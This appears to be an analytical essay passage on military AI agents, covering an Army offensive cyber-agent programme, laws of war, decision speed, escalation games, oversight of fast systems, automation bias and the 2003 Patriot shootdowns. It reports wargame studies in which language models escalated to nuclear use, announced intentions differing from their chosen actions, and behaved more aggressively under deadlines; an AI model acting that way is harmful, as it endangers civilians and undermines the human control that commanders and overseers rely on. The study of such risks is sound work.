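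There is no public sign of a working tool. In October the programme's organisers narrowed 65 proposals to five, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* reports that they selected one candidate on 8 October for a future contract. The command didn't answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage. Its documents list the capabilities it wants, and an agent that is both hard to detect and independent would be a considerable advance on the easily detected frameworks that hackers now use.

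### Blocking is easier to undo than attacking

An agent defending the Army's network works on computers that the Army owns and can inspect. If it blocks a supply clerk by mistake, an administrator can lift the block, and the audit trail shows what happened.

Such mistakes could be common. The Army's existing monitoring software, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity about 90 per cent of the time, according to Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser. That figure doesn't measure how often it flags harmless activity. Suppose that a network handles a million events a day, 1,000 of them malicious, and that the software catches 900 of those but also flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would then raise 9,990 false alarms, and if it automatically blocked everything it flagged, about eleven in every twelve blocks would hit something harmless. Such a system is tolerable up to a point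 because its blocks can be reversed, but an artillery unit could still lose a connection for ten minutes when it needs it.

An attacking agent enters systems that its owner knows much less well than its own networks. Hackers often work through other people's computers, so an agent pursuing an enemy may enter the systems of a business or a public service. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the security firm Abundant, asked whether an agent might disable an American water utility because an adversary was using the utility's computers. If an Army agent did this, deleting it afterwards would not get the utility running again.

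Attacks are also easy to blame on the wrong party. The victim may see only the last computer the attack passed through, which could belong to a hospital in a third country. An agent that erases itself removes evidence the victim might have used to correct the mistake. If the victim's systems strike back automatically, they could escalate a conflict with someone who had no part in the attack.

### When does the law treat it as an attack?

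In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), Dutch officers and scholars Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers examine the law on such operations. They point out that most offensive cyber operations probably take place in peacetime, when human rights law and other rules apply instead of international humanitarian law.

During an armed conflict, the legal limits on a cyber operation depend largely on whether it counts as an "attack". Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which lawyers take to mean acts likely to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law. States disagree about whether a computer that stops working without physical harm is "damaged", and whether data is an "object". Copying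 secrets normally wouldn't count as an attack. ECHOTRIBBLE's documents describe the possibility of deleting a target or disabling it for a day, and whether either would count is disputed.

Pouw and Pijpers imagine two allies using the same autonomous malware, which disables enemy military systems and then severely affects civilian ones. One ally considers this an attack and has to apply the full targeting rules, while the other considers it an ordinary military operation and doesn't. Both have a general duty to spare civilians, but the second has far fewer specific obligations. States therefore have an incentive to design operations that do great harm while staying just below the threshold for an attack.

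If the operation is an attack, the rule of distinction requires the attacker to direct it only at military objectives. It is hard to tell from the outside who uses a server, and soldiers and civilians may share it. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander has to estimate that harm beforehand, which is difficult if the agent will choose its own route. The law also places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan and decide upon an attack", but an agent makes many of the decisions after people have finished planning.

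The two are broadly right to argue that AI is not the original source of most of these problems, because the law was already abstract and networks already mixed military and civilian uses. But a human hacker who discovers that a server belongs to a water utility can stop and ask a lawyer, whereas an agent built for minimal contact with its operators would have to recognise the problem and stop by itself.

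An agent that picks its own path through a network may be unable to determine which country it is in, and so whether it is on neutral territory. The fifth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids belligerents to move troops or convoys of munitions across a neutral country, but it doesn't require neutrals to stop them using its telegraph and telephone cables. The treaty doesn't mention software, so it has to be applied by analogy. Ordinary internet traffic passing through a neutral country resembles a telegram, while an agent that installs itself on a computer there and launches an attack from it is closer to a convoy, or even a base.

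### Does it matter that adversaries will use agents anyway?

Pugh replies to such worries that hostile actors may use AI to do harm whatever the Army's policy is, so "we can't shy away from fully embracing the technology". The ARTEX campaigns support this argument when it is applied to defence. Microsoft describes an agent that went from searching for a way in to removing data in five minutes. A person who has to read an alert and find a supervisor will often be too late to stop such an attack.

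The argument is much weaker for ECHOTRIBBLE, since an agent that deletes files on an enemy's network doesn't keep intruders out of the Army's own network. Disabling the computers behind an attack may sometimes be the best way to stop it, as commanders could argue, but those computers could belong to the water utility. In most of the documented campaigns, the adversaries have also kept people choosing targets and reviewing results, so matching them wouldn't require minimal oversight.

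Pugh has suggested that the right amount of human involvement may depend on the circumstances. Breaking Defense reports that the Army is considering a "risk continuum", under which defensive agents might get more freedom during a conflict than in peacetime. This makes sense if the alternative is losing the network. But the agents would then have the most freedom when the Army had the least time to check their actions, and probably little experience of how they behave with that much freedom.

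## How much faster would operations run, and would speed make crises more dangerous?

Supporters of military AI agents expect them above all to save time. In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) predict that agents will cut planning work from days or weeks to seconds. Two of the three are executives at Scale AI, which sells such systems. Even if they are right about planning, a whole operation will speed up much less, because people and physical machines still do some of the steps.

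### The arithmetic of a faster cycle

Suppose a headquarters needs 60 minutes to get from a first sighting to an order. Software could do 40 minutes of that work, such as combining sensor reports and drafting options, while the other 20 minutes are human judgment. Making the software's part 100 times faster would cut it to 24 seconds. The whole cycle would then take 20 minutes and 24 seconds, slightly less than three times as fast as before. Even infinitely fast software would make the cycle only three times as fast. The part of a job that doesn't speed up limits the gain for the whole, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

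Human judgment took a third of the old cycle and takes 98 per cent of the new one. Better software can save at most another 24 seconds, while dropping the human step would make the cycle 51 times faster again. A commander who wants much more speed would therefore have to shorten or drop that step. Shortening it may have much the same effect as dropping it, since ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that compressed decision windows turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Extra officers could review more decisions at once, but each decision would still take 20 minutes.

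Many operations also include steps that software can't speed up. A drone flying at 60 km/h needs 30 minutes to reach a target 30 kilometres away, however quickly somebody chose the target.

| Version of the cycle | Machine work | Human judgment | Flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 min | 20 min | 30 min | 90 min |
| Machine work 100 times faster | 0.4 min | 20 min | 30 min | 50.4 min |
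| Faster, with no human step | 0.4 min | None | 30 min | 30.4 min |
| Faster, with the officer deciding during the flight | 0.4 min | 20 min, during the flight | 30 min | 30.4 min |

The last two versions take equally long. If the crew launches the drone first and the officer decides while it is on its way, human judgment adds no time, so removing the officer would not make the operation faster. This approach requires a radio link that survives jamming and a weapon that can turn back, and the enemy may treat the launch itself as an attack.

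Removing the person from a decision helps most when nothing has to move physically, as in a computer network, or when a threat arrives within seconds, as with a missile heading for a ship. In a long campaign, resupply often sets the pace. A force that fires five times as fast uses up its ammunition in a fifth of the time, and Ukraine's ground robots already needed reloading every two days.

### Hyperwar

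Some writers expect machines to take over most decisions in war. Amir Husain, who founded the AI company SparkCognition, and the retired Marine general John Allen called this prospect "hyperwar". *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (Husain, 2021) describes automation speeding up every part of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) until the loop collapses and people control few of the decisions. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, Chinese scholars write of a similar battlefield "singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for people to control.

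In Husain's example, an AI system divides the battlefield into a grid and calculates the balance of forces in every cell. It then looks for the plan that gains the biggest local advantages with the least movement, and repeats the calculation as things change. No commander could follow thousands of these calculations, so a small force using such a system might outnumber a larger one wherever it mattered.

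However, the forces still have to travel between the cells. If a boat needs an hour to reach the next cell, a one-second calculation doesn't get it there sooner, and the enemy may have moved by the time it arrives. Hyperwar is therefore most plausible for jamming, air defence and cyber operations, where the forces are already in place or don't need to move, and much less plausible for a whole land campaign.

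### The speed race as a game

A state that wants to keep human approval might still remove it for fear that its rival will do so first. A simple game shows when this fear makes sense. Two states each choose whether to keep human approval for their fastest systems. The best outcome for each state is that both keep it, and the worst is that it keeps approval while the other doesn't. The numbers below are one state's payoffs, and only their relative sizes matter.

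| | Rival keeps the check | Rival removes the check |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps the check** | 4 | 0 |
| **State removes the check** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability the state assigns to its rival keeping the check. Keeping its own check earns the state 4*p* on average, and removing it earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Keeping the check is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A state that thinks the probability is 60 per cent will therefore remove its check, even though both states would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which a state would remove its check even if it were certain that its rival would not.

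The zero in the table matters a lot. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer defend something like it when they warn that the West could never recover the lost ground if it let its adversaries move first. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* quotes Scale AI's co-founder Alex Wang, who imagined victory "before technologically inferior forces even grasp that the game is under way".

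But a slower side can often survive a first strike. If survival raises the value of being the slower side from zero to 1.5, a state should keep the check as long as it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to do the same. If the value rises above 2, the state should keep the check whatever its rival does. Iran was still attacking American forces nine months after the first American strikes, which supports a value well above zero.

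Errors by the systems also weaken the argument. Suppose that removing the check causes accidents that lower a state's payoff by one point, whether or not its rival has removed the check too. The bottom row becomes 2 and 1, and the required confidence again falls to one-third. A state that expects its fast systems to cause accidents therefore has a selfish reason to slow them down.

The race would also ease if each side could see that the other was holding back, because *p* would rise. This is the hardest condition to meet. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't detect a change in a software setting, which may be all it takes to remove an approval step. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if states used today's models for such decisions, because nobody can yet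 verify whether an advanced model will escalate.

Some precautions are worth taking even without verification. Breaking Defense reports that CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about how uncrewed craft could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China rejected or broke them. But a rule against collisions slows operations only slightly, so this result doesn't show that states should also accept slower decisions unilaterally.

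A middle course would be to require human approval for only some decisions. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, wants American command to support "exercising human authority at machine speed". People would approve decisions that commit a country to a course of action and supervise the faster ones. The division between the two would change with the pace of operations and the risk of escalation. This is sensible, but it depends on somebody recognising which decisions are dangerous, and in the strait example nobody did so with the convoy's scout drone.

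### How two systems can escalate without either owner intending it

Two navies might each leave an automated system to guard a disputed strait. One system sends 1.5 boats for every boat it sees approaching, while the other, built to de-escalate, sends only 0.8. Each full exchange multiplies the number of boats by 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2, so after ten exchanges there are about six times as many boats as at the start. If the product were below one, the number of boats would shrink with each exchange.

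Neither navy could discover this by testing its own system, because the result depends on both. The navy with the calmer system might reasonably believe its system could never cause an escalation. Speed determines how many exchanges take place before a person notices, though it doesn't change the growth per exchange. If ten exchanges happen at a rate of one a day, the two governments have ten days to telephone each other, compared with ten minutes at a rate of one a minute.

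The brief crash on American stock markets on 6 May 2010 shows how programs that each follow a simple rule can produce a result that none of their owners chose. According to the regulators' investigation, an investment firm used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace set by recent trading volume and regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent during the day, with much of the drop in a few minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Economists still argue about how much the first program contributed.

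In some ways war would be worse than the analogy suggests. The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. No authority can pause two hostile navies or undo a sinking. But boats take hours to arrive, which leaves time for a person to step in, whereas the trading programs could react to each other within a fraction of a second. Cyber operations resemble the market most closely, because software can carry out its decisions as soon as it makes them.

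Misunderstanding can make the loop worse. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird notes that a state may reduce its attacks to signal that it wants to talk. A weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could respond to the lull by attacking harder. It could also mistake a show of resolve for preparation for an attack.

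In Laird's main example, autonomous swarms make a crisis more dangerous even when they work as intended. In a hypothetical war around 2030, NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, to help drive out an invading force. Russia's nuclear forces share some networks with these targets, so Moscow might think NATO was preparing to disarm it, and might use its nuclear weapons while it still could. Crewed aircraft could cause the same fear, but swarms would add to it by leaving Moscow less time to find out what NATO intended.

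Governments also disagree about what an attack on an uncrewed machine means. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone as a "hazard to navigation", and the United States called the seizure unlawful. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* uses the case to show how ambiguous the thresholds for escalation are. It adds that states may take bigger risks when no crew is in danger. Two automated systems in a strait would have to apply rules that their governments have never agreed on.

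### The false alarm of 1983, and nuclear command

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* describes how, on the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell the high command whether the attack was real. He didn't yet trust the new system and thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Some minutes later, when ground radars would have picked up real missiles, they detected none. The satellites had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

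Petrov could not launch anything, so a wrong report would not necessarily have started a war. The Soviet leaders would still have had to decide how to respond, but they would have had only minutes. Relations with Washington were terrible, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

Delay helped here because better evidence was on its way. A faster computer using the same satellite data would have produced the wrong answer sooner. Delay would have helped much less if no radar had been able to check the warning, or if waiting had made retaliation impossible. Nuclear states put their weapons on submarines and in hardened silos so that they can wait and still be able to retaliate.

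Some automated systems might be as sceptical as Petrov. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that a model trained on past events would tend to treat war as unlikely, because wars between states are rare. This is a reasonable assumption for a statistical warning model but a less safe one for a language model, whose training text contains a lot about nuclear strategy and very little about routine radar shifts when nothing happened.

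All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). These promises concern the final decision, but AI could still shape the warnings and options that leaders receive. James Johnson, then at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, argues that even this influence would be destabilising if it displaced human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. Petrov's doubts support that worry, though other officers might have believed the warning.

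A state might also have reasons to automate its response. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack destroyed its leadership. CSIS calls it automated, while other accounts say it left the last step to officers in a bunker. Such a system can make a crisis calmer, because leaders who are sure of retaliation don't need to hurry. But CSIS warns that an attack that blinded its owner's sensors could set it off. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. Reduced human control could therefore make automation useful to a government as well as dangerous.

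### Wargames with people

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which both sides had autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were in order to signal resolve. This is worrying because a side that signals resolve by giving its machines more freedom also leaves itself less time to correct them. The report is exploratory, and a wargame like this can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

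CSIS ran a more controlled test in 2023, with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. In the scenario, two nuclear powers confronted each other over a smaller state. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups and gave only one group an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. The rival followed a fixed script that escalated over three rounds, up to conventional strikes on the players' early-warning radars. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24.

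The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. In both, more than 60 per cent of the players combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and none relied on military force alone. This counts against the idea that the mere presence of AI makes leaders reckless, but a test with 29 players could easily have missed a moderate effect. The test also provides little evidence about speed, because it varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not the pace of the crisis.

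### Wargames with AI models

The newer experiments let AI models make the decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five escalated, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected their choices. The models in both studies are now old, and later studies have used better ones.

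Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, for 329 turns in all. In each turn, both players did the following:

1. They assessed the situation, the opponent and their own abilities.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

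Neither player saw the other's choice before making its own. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and only that player knew about the replacement.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear threat or took another nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

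The most useful result on speed is that GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but it won six out of eight with one and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. Both of its all-out nuclear wars came from the accident rule, which pushed already extreme choices to the top of the scale. Gemini chose all-out war once. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, a model that looked peaceful in a test without time pressure could behave very differently when time was short.

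*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) points to a different cause, the aims the AI players are given. League and Dawson gave two AI-run nuclear powers a border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players found a way out, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. After Red, one of the two powers, received new tactical nuclear weapons, they found a way out again, this time without demonstrations. The game became nuclear only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

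They ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Their result still matters because an autonomous operational system always has an assigned aim. An order to keep a strait open is closer to Red's instructions in the third game than to the freedom of the first two.

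In the largest test, a benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, eight models gave about 380,000 answers to questions about nuclear policy based on 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

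The 2 per cent and 95 per cent figures are less contradictory than they look, because the first is a rate per answer and Payne's is a share of games. An average game had about 16 turns with two players, or some 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one use (1 − 0.98³¹). Differences in models, scenarios and formats must account for the rest of the gap. A system that runs for a month could make thousands of decisions, so a rate that looks reassuring for a single answer might still be far too high.

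A model's advice can also depend on details a commander would not expect to matter, such as the language it reasons in. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without risk of retaliation. In the version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones, while several other models recommended one nearly every time in any language. In a further test with an English prompt, telling Sonnet to reason in Japanese instead of English cut the rate from 93 to 37 per cent.

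| Experiment | Players | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2020 | People with autonomous systems | An exploratory wargame | Speed led to unintended escalation |
| CSIS, 2023 | Experienced people | 29 players | Knowing the rival's AI level made no significant difference |
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Five AI models | Simulated crises among several countries | All escalated, with rare nuclear use |
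| Payne, 2026 | Three AI models | 21 games | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Eight AI models | About 380,000 answers | Nuclear use under 2%, unstable answers |
| Touchent, 2026 | Nine AI models | 30 runs for each condition | Launch rates changed with language in some models |
| League and Dawson, 2026 | AI models | Three versions, a few runs each | Nuclear use only after one side received an aim |

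### Do these choices predict what a fielded system would do?

These experiments don't support a forecast such as "an AI commander will use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of crises". The players were general-purpose models given invented countries or a list of answers to choose from. A fielded system would have its own instructions, data, tools and mission limits, and it probably wouldn't have access to nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues say that each configured system needs its own tests. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does not claim that models behave as human leaders or states do.

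The game format may also bring out more aggression than a direct question would. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but took part when the same decision was a move in a board game. But an armed force might well train its models not to refuse military questions.

The experiments are better evidence that models' behaviour is unstable. Deadlines, assigned aims, the choice of language and simple repetition all changed what models did, and all would be present in a real headquarters. That is a good reason not to infer how a system would behave in a fast crisis from how it behaves in calm conditions.

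### How speed could make a crisis safer

Faster software could also give officers more time to decide. If the headquarters in the example at the start of this section still has 60 minutes, and its software finishes in 24 seconds, officers get 59.6 minutes for judgment instead of 20. They could use the extra time to call an ally, wait for data from a second sensor or ask the other government what it is doing.

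Whether commanders get more time to think depends on what sets the deadline. A missile already in flight sets a fixed deadline, so faster analysis leaves them more time. If the deadline depends on how fast the rival acts, both sides can save 40 minutes of work and still end up with less time to think. Commanders may also use the saved time to work on more targets.

Better information can also make crises less dangerous. CSIS argues that states often fight because they misjudge each other's strength or intentions, and that much writing about dangerous machine speed overlooks how good analysis reduces this uncertainty. In its games, the players used AI mainly to understand the situation and wanted direct contact with the other side. They also worried that the rival's automated warning systems might wrongly flag extra reconnaissance flights as preparations to attack, so one side's search for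 information could increase the other side's fear.

Speed is probably easiest to justify in defence. A state whose interceptors can stop a sudden drone attack has less reason to strike first or to remove the human check from its own attacks. In the game above, good defences raise the payoff of being slower, so the state can keep its check even if it trusts the rival less. For this, only decisions about incoming weapons need to be fast.

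But a defence can frighten the other side if it also protects an attacker from retaliation. Laird expects Russia to see autonomous weapons as part of a larger American arsenal that could destroy many of Russia's nuclear forces, with missile defences to intercept any surviving missiles. A national missile defence combined with a fast strike force might pose that threat, but a gun that protects one ship does not. A rival can at least count interceptors and see where they are, but it can't see the software that controls them.

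## Can people control a system that acts for days at machine speed?

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 doubted that having a person approve every use of force is enough to keep people in control. Officials often promise such approval in response to worries about speed. A person can be present at every decision and still have little influence over any of them, and this becomes more likely when a system runs for weeks.

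### Three forms of control

A commander can require human approval for each action (in the loop), have people supervise the system with the power to stop it (on the loop), or set mission limits in advance, which are the only control when people are out of the loop. Most real operations would combine the three.

| Form of control | What the person must know | Time needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
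| Approving each action | What the target is, what evidence supports this and what harm the action may do | Seconds to hours for every proposal | Proposals arrive too fast to check, or nobody listed a dangerous action as needing approval |
| Supervising with power to stop | What the system is doing, what it will do next and what it should be doing | Constant attention, plus enough warning to step in | Attention fades, the link breaks, or the harm comes before the stop command |
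| Setting mission limits in advance | How the system will behave in situations that haven't happened yet | Hours or days beforehand, none during the action | The limits are too loose, or the situation changes |

A person supervising a fast system may not have time to stop it. Suppose an officer needs 15 seconds to notice something odd, 20 to work out what is wrong and 5 to send the stop command. That takes 40 seconds, so the officer can't prevent harm that the system does within 30, even with full attention and a working stop button. ARI wants American law to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. The officer in this example would need all five seconds just to send the stop command, which leaves no time to work out whether to send it.

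Limits set in advance take no human time during the action, so they can work at any speed. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which units may use decision-support software, and prepare to change its settings as conditions change. Limits that are easier to enforce tend to cover less of what matters. Ordinary software can enforce "attack only inside this zone, and only until Friday". "Do nothing that endangers the convoy" covers far more, but it relies on the system to recognise danger.

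### How many people does it take to check 1,000 targets?

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The number of reviewers needed depends on how long it takes to review each target.

| Time per target | Total work | Reviewers needed at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | One, for less than a full shift |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | About 4 |
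| 30 minutes | 500 hours | About 21 |

One Israeli officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

Reviewing 1,000 targets a day at 30 minutes each would require 21 posts staffed in eight-hour shifts, or about 63 people a day, not counting cover for days off or second opinions. A force able to strike that many targets a day employs thousands of people, so if it reviews each target for 20 seconds, that is largely its own choice. Bursts are harder to staff. If half of the targets arrived within two hours, reviewing them in that time would take 125 people. With fewer reviewers, some targets would have to wait, which is usually acceptable for a building but may give a missile launcher time to drive away.

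According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers software, which analyses video from drones and other cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. If a person spent half an hour checking each one, the work would require about 36 people on duty around the clock. Many sightings would need much less time, because finding a truck doesn't mean proposing to attack it.

Time helps only if the reviewer has something to check the proposal against. Suppose the software has linked a militant's phone to a house, but the militant has given the phone to a cousin. An officer could study the phone records for half an hour and find them consistent, whereas a recent drone image or a call to an observer might expose the mistake in a minute. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a paper about road vehicles, explains why such checks are often missing.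 People use AI because they lack the time to build a complete picture themselves, so the person checking the AI usually lacks that time too.

The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. If officers have to explain every refusal but no approval, and their commander expects 1,000 strikes by morning, most will learn to approve. The number of reviewers, their access to independent evidence and their freedom to refuse therefore matter more than whether a person is present.

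### Do people follow bad advice from a machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment. Either error can cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the computer's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

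*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested when people change their minds in response to a machine's advice. About 9,000 adults took part, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

1. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback.
2. In each of ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to classify an aircraft with some of its features hidden.
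3. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.
4. Participants kept their answer or changed it.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too readily, and people with a lot know when to check it. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

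This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because some of the advice was right, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The fall at the top of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The statistical models explain at most about 2 per cent of the variation in people's choices, so a commander couldn't pick good supervisors just by asking how much they know about AI.

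In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covered the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. In only the rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for factors such as age, AI background and practice scores.

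The difference is large, and the cadets also paid more attention to the advisers' quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often for well-tested advisers as for others. But the study can't show that military training was the cause. Fewer than half of the cadets who were invited took part. They also took the test three years after the public, when ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. During practice, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The adjusted estimates allow for this gap, but people who are good at a task may still question advice in ways that a practice score doesn't measure.

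Kahn and colleagues' figures also suggest that needless distrust of AI was far more common than excessive trust, but this comparison looks doubtful. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. However, 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would have received advice about 524 times, and the analysis contains 516 rounds. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

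Neither experiment could test the errors of omission that a supervisor is there to prevent, in which the machine raises no alarm and the person misses the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Supervisors may therefore check a system least closely after it has performed well for three weeks.

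### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003, and both crew members died. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

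The inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, although the known threat from Iraq was much narrower, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria. The plane's identification transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had limited information about the airspace. Their training had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

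Commanders then added a safeguard, which contributed to the second incident. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened, drawing on the author's more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist. Batteries left their Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode a launcher would fire once it was ready. The interceptor launched at the false missile destroyed an American F-18 instead, killing the pilot.

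The officer had the authority to prevent the launch and hadn't meant to fire, but lacked an accurate idea of the system's state at that moment. The safeguard made that state harder to judge, because it turned a routine instruction into an order to shoot.

The Defense Science Board (2005) counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the campaign, so the Patriots' two mistaken shots amount to about one for every 20,000 flights. Even an error rate this low can be too high when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of their eleven targets were friendly aircraft.

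Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Hawley is also no longer sure what training would be adequate for such a job. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### What long duration adds

Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, Vane also worried about the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley argues that people are very bad at staying alert while nothing unusual happens. When something does happen, they are slow to notice it, and slower still to work out what is going on and take over.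 Over time they also lose the skills needed to do the job by hand.

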